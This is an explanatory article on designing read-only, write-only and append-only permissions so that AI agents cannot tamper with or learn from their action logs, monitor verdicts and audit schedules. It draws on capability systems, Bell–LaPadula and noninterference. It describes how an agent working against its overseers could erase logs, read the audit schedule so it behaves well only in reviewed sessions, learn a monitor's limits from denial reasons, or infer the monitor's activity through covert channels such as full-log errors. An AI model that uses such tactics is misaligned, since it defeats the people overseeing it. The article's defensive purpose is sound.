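# Write-only, read-only and append-only permissions for AI agents under oversight

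## An agent, its monitor and its log

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on a computer through tools, for example by running commands in a shell, editing files, browsing the web or sending email. People who deploy agents usually want to check what an agent did, so they keep a log of its actions and have a person or a program review it. The log and the agent's rules are files, often on the same machine where the agent works, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do with them. It could be allowed to read the log but not change it, to add entries without reading any, or to have full access. Computer systems have assigned unequal rights like these for more than fifty years, but the holder can now be a model that reads documentation, writes its own programs and tries something else when a first attempt fails.

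### The parts

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the harness "scaffolding software" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) calls it the runtime.

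When a request comes in, the harness builds a prompt from the request, its standing instructions, any stored memory and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps. Since every tool call passes through it, the harness is the obvious place to put the recorder, the component that writes the log.

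A monitor is a person, program or model that examines what the agent does. Some monitors read the log after the agent has acted. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that when security software raises an alert about something the company's coding agent, Codex, did, a second AI agent reviews the original request, tool calls, approvals and results in the Codex log and reports to the human security team. Other monitors check actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model checks the riskier tool calls before the harness runs them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic was making this the default for new sessions on most plans from August 14. The checking model's mistakes are a reason to keep a log as well. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*,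 it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

That log is often kept where the agent can reach it. Claude Code writes its transcripts as plain text files in the user's home directory, where, according to Anthropic's documentation page *claude directory*, "OS file permissions are the only protection." File permissions on a personal computer mostly separate one user account from another, and an agent's shell normally runs under the account of the person who started it. Unless a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can access) prevents it, the agent can open, edit or delete any file that person can, including the transcripts.

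This is less careless than it sounds, because the transcripts are meant for the developer's convenience, not as evidence against the program that produces them. Claude Code deletes most of them after 30 days by default, and the developer can turn them off. Codex can send its log to a separate server, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists that export as off by default.

The situation is worse for OpenClaw-type agents, which are open-source assistants that run on the user's own machine and can take on new skills. Pirch and colleagues found that in many of them the model, tools, memory and file access all operate inside one trust domain, and no lower layer of the system enforces a boundary between them. They examined four of these agents closely and rated system logging as missing or partial in each.

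### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) set out what became the standard way to record who may do what, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. A subject is a party that acts (Lampson's word was "domain"), and an object is a thing that needs protection. Each cell holds the subject's rights to the object, such as read or write, and an empty cell means no access. When a program tries to read a file, the file system looks up the cell and refuses if "read" isn't in it.

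The same thing in set notation, from *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025): take a set of subjects $S$, a set of objects $J$ and a set of actions $A$. The permission matrix $M$ gives every subject $u$ and object $i$ a subset $M_{ui} \subseteq A$, the actions that $u$ may take on $i$. A second matrix $B$ holds the actions that $u$ has actually requested. Access control is then the requirement that

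$$B_{ui} \subseteq M_{ui} \quad \text{for all } u \in S,\ i \in J.$$

A designer or administrator fixes $M$ in advance, and the running system tracks $B$. A system can store $M$ by column, as a list attached to each object, or by row, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use one object in stated ways.

Lampson's example of a debugger and the program it examines is roughly analogous to a monitor and an AI agent. The debugger has to be able to do everything the program can do, and it also has to protect itself and its data from the program's malfunctions. Lampson described a special "protected" right whose main use was to stop a program from taking away its debugger's access.

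*An Overview of Computer security* counts both users and the active entities that act on their behalf as subjects. An agent can therefore have its own row in the access matrix, with fewer rights than the person it works for. This isn't possible if the agent runs under that person's account, because the operating system then treats the two as a single subject.

The discussion below needs only four rights: read, append (add new entries), change (alter existing ones) and delete. Read-only access is the cell {read}. Write-only access is any cell that contains append or change but lacks read. Append-only access is any cell that contains append but lacks change and delete, whether or not it contains read.

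Write-only and append-only permissions overlap but are not the same. The cell {append} is both, since the agent can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The cell {read, append} is append-only, but it lets the agent read the whole log. The cell {append, change, delete} is write-only, but it is a very poor way to keep evidence because the agent can alter or erase entries.

### Two aims

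That last cell matters because people want these permissions both to keep the evidence intact and to limit what the agent learns, and the vocabulary blurs these two aims. Lampson already listed the destruction or modification of data and the unauthorized reading of it as different harms. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards, combines them in a single control, which calls for protecting audit information from "unauthorized access, modification, and deletion".

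Preserving a log and keeping the agent from reading it are separate aims, and either can succeed while the other fails. NIST suggests writing audit trails to hardware-enforced write-once media, such as recordable CDs. If an agent's log goes to such a disc and the agent may read it, every entry survives, but the agent can study all of them, including anything the log contains about how its overseers work. If the log is instead an ordinary file that the agent may write to but not read, the agent learns nothing from the contents but can overwrite all of it.

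So saying that an agent has "write-only access to its log" doesn't establish whether it can change or delete existing entries. Tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable but don't necessarily prevent them, serve only the first aim. NIST points out that moving the log to a separate machine can serve both aims, but this works only if the agent has no login there.

### A coding agent and five objects

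A coding agent at a small software company has a bug to fix. Five objects matter: the workspace, which is the folder with the code; the written rules, some of which are instructions for the model and some settings for the harness; the action log; the monitor's verdicts, which record what it approved, blocked or flagged; and the audit schedule, which lists the sessions a human will review later.

Suppose everything runs on one machine under one account. Then the matrix looks like this, with R for read, A for append, C for change and D for delete:

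| | Workspace | Written rules | Action log | Monitor's verdicts | Audit schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D |
| Recorder | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D |
| Monitor | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D | R A C D |

It's a silly-looking table, but it is what a single account amounts to. The trouble in the agent's row differs from column to column.

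Full access to the workspace is the least worrying, and an agent needs to edit code to fix it. But the workspace folder normally also contains the version history, which other safeguards rely on. Anthropic's auto mode lets edits inside the project go through unchecked, and Anthropic notes that people can review them in version control. That review is reliable only if the history is accurate, and an agent with full access can rewrite the history. OpenAI describes a default mode for local work in Codex that allows edits within the workspace but keeps the `.git` folder, which holds the history, read-only. Codex also has a "danger-full-access" mode that removes the file and network boundaries entirely.

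An agent can safely read its written rules, and even needs to, but harm can follow if it changes them. The harness settings are in effect part of the matrix, so an agent that can edit them can set the permissions in its own row. Codex keeps its configuration folders read-only for the same reason that it protects `.git`, and auto mode's default list of blocked actions includes modifying the agent's own permission settings. The instructions for the model are weaker than the settings even when nobody edits them. Pirch and colleagues point out that such files only guide the model's output and enforce nothing, so later text in the model's context can override them.

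An agent that can change or delete its log can destroy evidence. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues reported that most of the agents they tested could alter their own traces when they had full access. Read access to the log can expose credentials. Anthropic warns that when a tool reads a file of passwords or a command prints one, the password ends up in the transcript. An agent that can read old transcripts may therefore hold credentials from sessions unrelated to its present task.

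An agent that can change the monitor's verdicts can turn a block into an approval, so it must not have write access to them. Whether it should have read access is less clear. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the denial with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. The harness stops the agent only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic designed it this way because the monitor sometimes blocks harmless actions, and knowing the reason lets the agent recover instead of abandoning the job. But an agent with bad intentions can use the same information to learn roughly what the monitor will allow.

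Read access alone is enough to make the audit schedule useless. An agent that knows which sessions a human will check can behave well only in those. The agent doesn't need the schedule to fix a bug, so an empty cell, meaning no access, doesn't hinder that work.

An empty cell blocks an agent's access to an object, but the agent may still learn what the object contains from other sources. In a reply to NIST's request for information, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it has permission to read.

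### Three kinds of agent

How much each of these cells matters depends on why an agent might misuse it. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four causes of dangerous actions: the agent is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or it pursues a goal of its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes call for much the same permissions, so it is enough to distinguish agents that err, agents steered by malicious input, and agents that act against their overseers. NIST also lists deliberately backdoored models. These behave like steered agents, except that the attacker tampered with the model itself and doesn't need to plant instructions in a web page.

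In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. It had permission to make every deletion. Restricting its access to the log would not have prevented the mistake, but an intact log shows which emails were deleted. An agent like this would damage the log only by accident, so plain write protection does much to keep the log intact. Keeping the oversight secret gains very little here and can do harm, because a well-meaning agent works better when it can read the rules and understand why an action was denied. Credentials do need to be kept secret, however. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that ran into a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens, and old transcripts may contain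 tokens too.

An attacker who steers an agent may be able to extract any data the agent can read, and may want it to erase any data it can delete. Pirch and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's source code and default configuration, including log paths. That assumption seems right for open-source agents, and it means that putting a log in an obscure location doesn't protect it. Access restrictions have to hold even when the model tries to break them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that training the model to refuse is no substitute, because a model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time still allows it 1% of the time.

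An agent can act against its overseers without an attacker's involvement, and such an agent would benefit from every right in the table. Reading the verdicts and the audit schedule helps it even if it alters nothing. This is the case where limiting what the agent learns about its oversight could plausibly be worthwhile, in addition to keeping the evidence intact.

The people running an agent rarely know beforehand whether it is hostile or merely clumsy, but they have to choose one set of permissions anyway. Withholding the reasons for a denial might slow down a hostile agent, but it also takes away the explanation a clumsy one would have used to correct itself.

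## How capabilities grant and narrow permissions

Most operating systems store the access matrix by column. Each file has an access control list, which lists the accounts that may use the file and what each may do. When a program asks to open the log, the system checks the log's list for the account the program runs under.

A capability system stores the matrix by row, as the set of references that each program holds. The program can act only through those references, and the system doesn't look up whose program it is. An access control list works like the guest list at a door, and a capability works like a key. (The word has nothing to do here with how skilled a model is, which is what "capability" means in most writing about AI.)

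The idea goes back to a design that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966 for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, the C-list, and a program used a capability by giving its position in the list. The supervisor, the trusted core of the system, kept the list. A program couldn't forge a reference by making up a number, because number 4 meant whatever the supervisor had put in fourth place. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the supervisor's GRANT operation copies a capability into a subordinate program's list with specified rights, and UNGRANT deletes it.

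### The confused deputy

The two arrangements can in principle hold exactly the same permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains why the choice between them still matters, using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there called STAT, so the staff gave it a license to write any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

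Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have good reasons to write there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare did let programs declare whether they were using their own license or the user's, but soon found programs that needed more than two authorities. At one point Hardy counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in the rule for opening a file.

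Capabilities remove the problem because the reference that identifies a file is also the permission to write to it. The compiler uses its own reference to STAT for statistics and the user's reference to the debugging file for debugging output. A user who has no right to write to BILL has no reference to BILL to pass, so nobody needs to inspect file names.

An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its owner's access to email, code or payments, and it takes the names of files, accounts and recipients from whatever text it has read. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. In a demonstration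 with a mock payment system, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default path executed it. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", but a capability in the older sense also identifies the specific object it applies to. A list of tools that includes "update payout account" doesn't specify which account the agent may update.

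### Narrowing a reference to the log

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example should be able to add notes to a log, such as its reason for a change, but not read or alter anything there. A small program, the log service, owns the log. Narrowing then works like this:

1. The log service holds a reference to the log with all four rights, {read, append, change, delete}.
2. It makes a second reference to the same log that carries only {append}. Its own reference stays as it was.
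3. It hands the second reference to the agent.
4. The agent sends a note through that reference. The system finds "append" among the reference's rights and adds the note.
5. The agent tries to read the log through the same reference. The system finds no "read" there and refuses.

The agent can't add the missing right, because copying a reference can remove rights but never add them. If a reference carries the set of rights $R$, any copy made from it carries a set $R' \subseteq R$.

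FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has a capability system of this kind called Capsicum. Its capabilities are file descriptors, the handles a program gets when it opens files. According to FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)*, a newly opened file's descriptor starts with all capability rights, which a program can reduce but never expand. *cap_rights_limit(2)* specifies that a request for rights the descriptor lacks fails with the error ENOTCAPABLE.

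Capsicum has dozens of rights, and none of them is "append". The closest is CAP_WRITE, which permits writing but doesn't fix where in the file the data goes. To get an append-only descriptor, the log service has to open the log a second time in append mode, which makes the system put every write at the end, and then reduce the new descriptor to CAP_WRITE alone. These are the rights that matter most:

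| Right | What it permits | Agent gets it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_WRITE | Writing, which lands at the end if the file is open in append mode | Yes |
| CAP_READ | Reading | No |
| CAP_SEEK | Moving to another position; reads and writes at a chosen position also require it | No |
| CAP_FTRUNCATE | Cutting the file short | No |
| CAP_FCNTL | Changing the descriptor's flags, append mode among them | No |
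| CAP_MMAP_W | Writing through a memory mapping; includes CAP_WRITE and CAP_SEEK | No |

If the service opens the file without append mode, the descriptor is write-only but not append-only, and the agent's first write can overwrite the oldest entries.

The agent also shouldn't get a descriptor for the directory that holds the log, because FreeBSD warns that some directory rights can restore read access to a file that is otherwise unreadable. The agent's process also has to enter Capsicum's capability mode, which stops it from opening files by their global path names. Otherwise it could ignore the narrow descriptor and open the log by its path. This restriction is awkward for a coding agent, since many shell commands open files by path.

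seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core), offers a way to do this without giving the agent any file at all. Programs on seL4 exchange messages through endpoints. *Question on endpoint cap write permission*, a mailing-list post, cites version 6.0 of the manual, where Write permission on an endpoint capability allows sending. A log service could keep the receiving end and give the agent a capability that can only send. The service would then decide what to do with each message. In seL4 the receiver also gets a badge, a number attached to the capability that the sender used. If every agent's capability has its own badge, the service can record which agent sent an entry without relying on what the entry says.

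A right can do more than its name suggests. The same post points out that Write had a second effect in version 6.0: a program that received a capability through an endpoint without Write permission got a weakened copy.

### Delegation and revocation

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. With access control lists, someone would have to add each helper to the list of every object it needs. The holder of a capability can instead give the helper a copy, with fewer permissions if necessary.

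Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give an exact rule for this. Their capabilities are signed tokens. Suppose a parent agent's token allows action $a$ on resource $r$, for at most $b$ calls, until time $e$, and allows $d$ further levels of delegation. A token that the parent passes to a child, with values marked by a prime, is valid only if

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

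For example, a supervisor whose token allows five log entries within 30 seconds, with $d = 2$, could let a helper make three entries within 10 seconds, with $d' = 1$. The helper could delegate once more, but the recipient could not delegate further.

The inequality $b' \le b$ limits each child separately, so by itself it wouldn't stop a supervisor with five calls from giving five to each of ten helpers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a different system that prevents this by counting each use against the budgets of the process that acts and all of its ancestors, so the helpers together can't exceed the supervisor's budget.

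Capabilities are harder to revoke than permissions on an access control list. An administrator can remove a permission from a list by deleting a line, but a capability may already have been copied to programs that the grantor doesn't know about. The usual remedy is for the log service to give the agent a reference to a small forwarding program, which passes notes on to the log. When the service switches the forwarder off, the agent's reference and all copies of it stop working.

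Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao mostly rely on short permission lifetimes. In their example banking policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. To allow earlier revocation, the verifier traces a delegated token back through every level to the original and refuses it if any token in that chain is no longer valid.

If an agent can save and restore its state, an old snapshot may still contain revoked rights. When Zhang's system starts a copy from a snapshot, the copy keeps only the rights that the source still holds. Such mechanisms can't make a model forget what it has read, though, so an agent that read the audit schedule before losing access may still have it in its context.

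### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

Narrowing serves the old principle of least privilege, which holds that each program should have only the rights its task requires. For a conventional app, the developer can list those rights in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is harder for an agent, using the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different rights, but by now it has read text that strangers may have written. Clearing its context before setting the new rights would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

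The confused deputy problem returns even with true capabilities. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could tie a separate reference to each. A model holding five references chooses among them based on the text it reads, so text planted in a document can lead it to choose the wrong one.

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose limiting an agent's permissions by tracking where each part of a request came from. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named code repository. The agent may take text for the issue from the PDFs, but it must take the repository's name from the user. A language model proposes a short-lived permission, called a lease, which can narrow what the user authorized but not widen it. A deterministic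 checker accepts the lease only if every field comes from the source allowed to supply it.

Zheng and colleagues' system, IntentCap, accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-relevant events replayed from four benchmarks. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. This is good evidence that the source of a value matters, but weaker evidence about a working agent, because the events were replays and the researchers leave end-to-end attacks and attackers who adapt to the checker to future work.

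### Gateways for agents that can't hold credentials

Anyone who has a copy of a password or access key can use it, and a model that has read one can repeat it in an email or a log entry. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) therefore keeps the key in a broker, a separate program on the same machine. The agent asks for permission to do something specific, such as send one type of request to one address, and gets a handle that works only in its own session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the session, the expiry time, the number of calls left, the destination, the form of the request and whether the message is a replay of an earlier one. If these checks pass, the broker inserts the key and sends the request. It then removes any credentials from the response, so the agent never sees the key.

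Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. When prompts tried to extract a key for a web service, both of the other systems leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, none of the three leaked a key for SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote machines) or allowed an unauthorized use. All three also completed every harmless request. The experiment confirms that an agent can't reveal a key it never had, which the design nearly guaranteed. It doesn't show that the broker's checks prevent misuse of the handle, because the other two systems allowed no misuse either. The perfect completion rate is also weak evidence that CapSeal doesn't interfere with legitimate work, since it rests on one harmless scenario for web requests and one for SSH.

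AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, is aimed at misuse. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks seven conditions:

- The agent isn't in a sandbox as a result of earlier behavior.
- The tool is in the catalog.
- Sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
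- The agent already holds the permissions that this one depends on.
- The new permission wouldn't form a forbidden combination with those it holds.

If all seven hold, the engine issues a token. A separate gateway then verifies the token and checks that it hasn't expired or been revoked, has calls left, and matches the agent, action and resource. Unlike the classic design, in which possession was enough, this one checks the agent's identity, so another agent can't use a stolen token. The agent sees its tools, the purposes it may declare and the reason for any refusal.

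Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested this with two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Loss in completed tasks when no attack took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
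| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The reductions in attacks are large and rest on about a thousand attacked cases per benchmark. The losses on harmless tasks are less certain, because those sets had only 97 and 51 tasks, and each loss amounts to between three and seven tasks in a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own tool lists and task descriptions, an advantage that a real deployment lacks, though they finalized them before the tests. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted the agent's written answer, which no tool gateway controls, or got through gaps in the policy.

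The trust score in such a system can punish honest mistakes. It starts at 0.8. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal action closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. Three refusals in a row bring it to 0.274, and below 0.3 the agent loses all its permissions. The example banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal, even a mistaken one, lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions before it can send money again. That seems about right for a hostile agent, but a clumsy one could be unable to send money for the rest of the job.

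Zhang's Agent libOS deals with agents that acquire new tools, write their own and start further agents. Under its rules, gaining tools never gives an agent more authority over existing resources. An operation goes ahead only if the process is live, holds the right capability, stays within the limits of its task, has the approval of a policy or a person, stays within its budget and goes through one of the system's typed operations. Human approval can't make up for a missing capability, and neither can a log entry, because no record in the system counts as permission. Otherwise, an agent allowed to append to a log might write "approved" there and have another component treat the entry as permission.

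In 33 scripted tasks run without a model, Agent libOS allowed none of the unauthorized effects and wrongly refused none of the permitted ones. A simple wrapper around the same tools and a wrapper that asked for confirmation each let through 20 unauthorized effects. Zhang also switched off individual protections. Without the rule that narrows a child process's rights, one unauthorized effect got through, so the rule blocks at least one effect that the other protections miss. In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and finished the job. A system that failed one time in ten could easily pass 12 runs, however, and Zhang did not run those jobs without Agent libOS, so its effect on the completion rate is unknown.

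### What a missing reference hides

Capabilities limit what a program can find out as well as what it can do. An agent that holds an append-only reference to the log and no reference to the monitor can't request the monitor's verdicts. Guessing the monitor's name doesn't help, because a name alone grants no access. Systems with access control lists tend to reveal a little more, since many return "permission denied" for a file that exists and "no such file" for one that doesn't.

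An ordinary program learns things mostly through the references it holds, but a language model also has knowledge that it didn't get through any reference. Its training data may include public descriptions of how Claude Code or Codex checks an agent's actions, and its prompt may mention that someone will review the session. Withholding a reference therefore doesn't reliably hide that a monitor exists or roughly how it works. It can still hide facts that arose after training and never entered the model's context, such as the verdict on the last action or which sessions are on this week's audit schedule.

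Zhang assumes that an attacker may know the names of tools, files, endpoints and snapshots, so the design relies on the attacker lacking the authority to use them. The system still hides what it can, so a caller must show that it may use a remote service before it can look up the service's hidden registry details. Showing a model less needn't stop it from working. In 15 paired runs, Zhang gave a model either every tool description at the start or a short list from which it could request more. The model reached the right end state in all 15 runs under both conditions, but it averaged 6.6 model calls per run with the short list, compared with 3.7 with the full set.

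How much an agent gains from knowing about a gateway depends on how the gateway decides. Mellafe Zuvic had the model GLM-5.2 attack the gateway ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told it the reason for every refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused all of them. The test was small, with one attacker and 40 rounds, but the result is unsurprising because knowing about a fixed list of permitted accounts doesn't change the list. Knowledge can still help an attacker find a bug, and an earlier ScopeGate prototype had one in its check on amounts. A monitor that judges each action individually, as the model behind Claude Code's auto mode does, is more vulnerable to an agent that learns from refusals. Even an agent that is only allowed to append to a log usually learns something, if only that its write succeeded.

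## Write-only access and what it still reveals

The standard account of writing without reading comes from military computing. In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the MITRE Corporation modeled how one computer could hold documents of different secrecy levels and serve people with different clearances. One of the model's basic permissions lets a program alter an object it can't read. Engineers later used the model to check real systems.

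### The Bell–LaPadula rules

Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in simpler notation. Observing an object means getting information out of it, and altering an object means putting information in. The four access modes are the four ways to combine these:

| Mode | Observe | Alter |
|---|---|---|
| Write (w) | Yes | Yes |
| Read (r) | Yes | No |
| Append (a) | No | Yes |
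| Execute (e) | No | No |

The names are misleading. "Write" access includes reading, and "append" means write-only rather than append-only access, so it also allows overwriting. "Execute" is odd too, because on real hardware the results of running a program reveal something about its contents.

Every object $n$ has a classification. Every subject $u$ has a clearance, which is the highest level it may ever work at, and a current level, which can't exceed the clearance. Write $x \ge y$ if someone cleared for level $x$ may see information at level $y$. The first rule, called the simple security property, applies to all subjects:

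$$u \text{ can observe } n \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{clearance}(u) \ge \mathrm{class}(n).$$

The second rule, called the star property, applies to every subject that the designers haven't explicitly declared trusted:

$$u \text{ can alter } n \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(n) \ge \mathrm{level}(u),$$

$$u \text{ can observe } n \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{level}(u) \ge \mathrm{class}(n).$$

People often shorten the two rules to "no read up, no write down". The ban on writing down exists because people run programs made by others. A malicious program started by someone with a high clearance could read a secret file and copy it into a public one, and the ban on reading up alone wouldn't stop it.

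If the agent has a low level $L$ and the oversight store (the log, the monitor's verdicts and the audit schedule) has a high level $H$, then $H \ge L$ holds and $L \ge H$ doesn't. The rules exclude read and write modes because both let the agent observe the store, which requires $L \ge H$. They permit append mode, which requires only $H \ge L$, so the agent may alter the store but not read it.

Because both rules protect only secrecy, the same derivation permits the agent to overwrite the verdicts and the audit schedule, which is absurd. An access matrix added to these rules can remove those rights, and the Biba model, a counterpart of Bell–LaPadula, addresses integrity.

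The rules also restrict the monitor. A monitor at level $H$ may read the agent's workspace but may not write to anything at level $L$, so it can't send the agent a verdict. Claude Code's auto mode returns each denial with a reason, which would violate the star property unless the designers declared the monitor a trusted subject. The star property doesn't limit what a trusted subject may write to lower levels.

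Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step leads to an insecure one, a result they called the Basic Security Theorem. The theorem holds for almost any property of a state, so it is no evidence that the two rules define security well. Rushby reports that John McLean proved practically the same theorem for a model with the star property reversed, in which programs could only move information from secret files to less secret ones. Rushby also describes programs that leak secrets through the Bell-LaPadula model's operation for changing levels, although every state along the way satisfies both rules.

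Rushby also made explicit Bell and LaPadula's unstated assumption that an operation's output depends only on objects the user may observe. A log service that returns "disk full" breaks this assumption, because the response depends on a store that the agent may not observe. An access matrix that gives the agent only append mode would still look correct.

### A test for revealing nothing

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started from outputs instead of permissions. They modelled a computer as a machine that changes state with each command and shows each user an output. Let $w$ be a history, meaning a sequence of commands together with the users who gave them. Let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after that history, and let $p_G(w)$ be the same history with everything done by the group $G$ removed. Then $G$ is noninterfering with a second group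 $G'$ if

$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(p_G(w)) \quad \text{for all histories } w \text{ and all } u \in G'.$$

We can test whether the system's replies reveal a monitor's actions to an agent by deleting those actions from a history, running the rest again, and comparing the output the agent sees. If the output is exactly the same for every possible history, the agent can learn nothing about the monitor's actions from the replies.

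Suppose a log has room for three entries, and the monitor stores its own notes there. The agent adds an entry, and the monitor adds two notes. When the agent tries to add another entry, it gets the reply "full". Without the monitor's notes, the reply would have been "stored". The replies differ, so the channel fails the test, and the agent can infer that someone else has written to the log.

The test restricts only the monitor, whose actions must not affect what the agent sees. The agent's writes may affect what the monitor sees, since that is the purpose of the log. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it interferes with nobody outside it, because its members can observe outsiders without being observed.

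Passing the test is still weaker than revealing nothing at all, in several ways:

- Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model's output function includes everything the system shows a user. If the model has no clock, a reply that arrives late looks the same as one that arrives early, and a system that leaks through delays can pass.
- The test removes the monitor's actions but not the store's initial contents. A system could display an audit schedule that was in the store from the beginning and still pass.
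- Goguen and Meseguer exclude what a user can work out by combining pieces of information that it is allowed to have.

Claims that engineers have proved noninterference for a particular system also need a close reading. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what each proof guarantees.

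A monitor that blocks actions can't be invisible, because the agent notices when an action doesn't happen. Goguen and Meseguer considered it "unnecessarily dangerous" to admit trusted processes that may do anything, and preferred to state exactly what such a process may do. In their framework, if $A$ is the set of commands that deliver verdicts, the policy can require that everything the monitor does outside $A$ is noninterfering with the agent. The monitor can then affect what the agent sees only through its verdicts, but the policy doesn't limit how much those verdicts reveal.

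### What comes back from a write

A covert channel lets information flow in a way that no permission was meant to allow. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) credits the idea to a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson, who also set out the access matrix. Whether a path counts as covert depends on the policy. If the designers mean to send the agent a verdict, that verdict isn't covert, however much the agent learns from it.

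Gligor argues that looking for covert channels makes no sense where users can share their own files as they like, because a malicious program there can release the data by ordinary means. The same applies to an agent that runs under its owner's account and can open the log directly. Covert channels start to matter once the harness or the operating system blocks that direct access.

With that route blocked, an agent that sends an entry to a log can still get several kinds of information in return.

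An acknowledgement such as "Entry stored" shows the agent that the log service is running. If the service sends it only after the monitor has processed the entry, it also reveals that the monitor is running and roughly how fast it works.

**Error codes.** Millen (1987) points out that messages denying access to an object can themselves reveal information, as when "permission denied" confirms that a file exists. But an error code is harmless if it depends only on what the agent sent. The agent would get "Malformed entry: the date is missing" whatever the monitor had done, so the message passes the noninterference test. An honest agent can also use it to fix the entry.

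**Full-disk errors.** Any storage that both sides share can leak information, as in the three-entry log. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* warns about the same problem in a server with a finite request queue. If several clients can add and remove requests, they can signal to each other by whether the queue is full. Gligor describes two remedies for shared memory: allocating the space in advance or dividing it by security level. For a log, that means giving each agent a fixed quota. A full-disk error then depends only on how much that agent has written, which it already knows. The drawback is that one agent's space can sit empty while another agent runs out.

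**Name collisions.** If the agent chooses the name of a new entry and the service returns "name already taken", the agent learns that somebody else used that name. Goguen and Meseguer give a similar example, in which a file doesn't exist at the start and the commands that create or change it are noninterfering with a user. The system then has to keep reporting to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created it. A log service can avoid such false reports by giving each agent its own set of names or by choosing the names itself. But it shouldn't number all entries in one shared sequence, because gaps between an agent's own numbers would reveal how many entries others had written.

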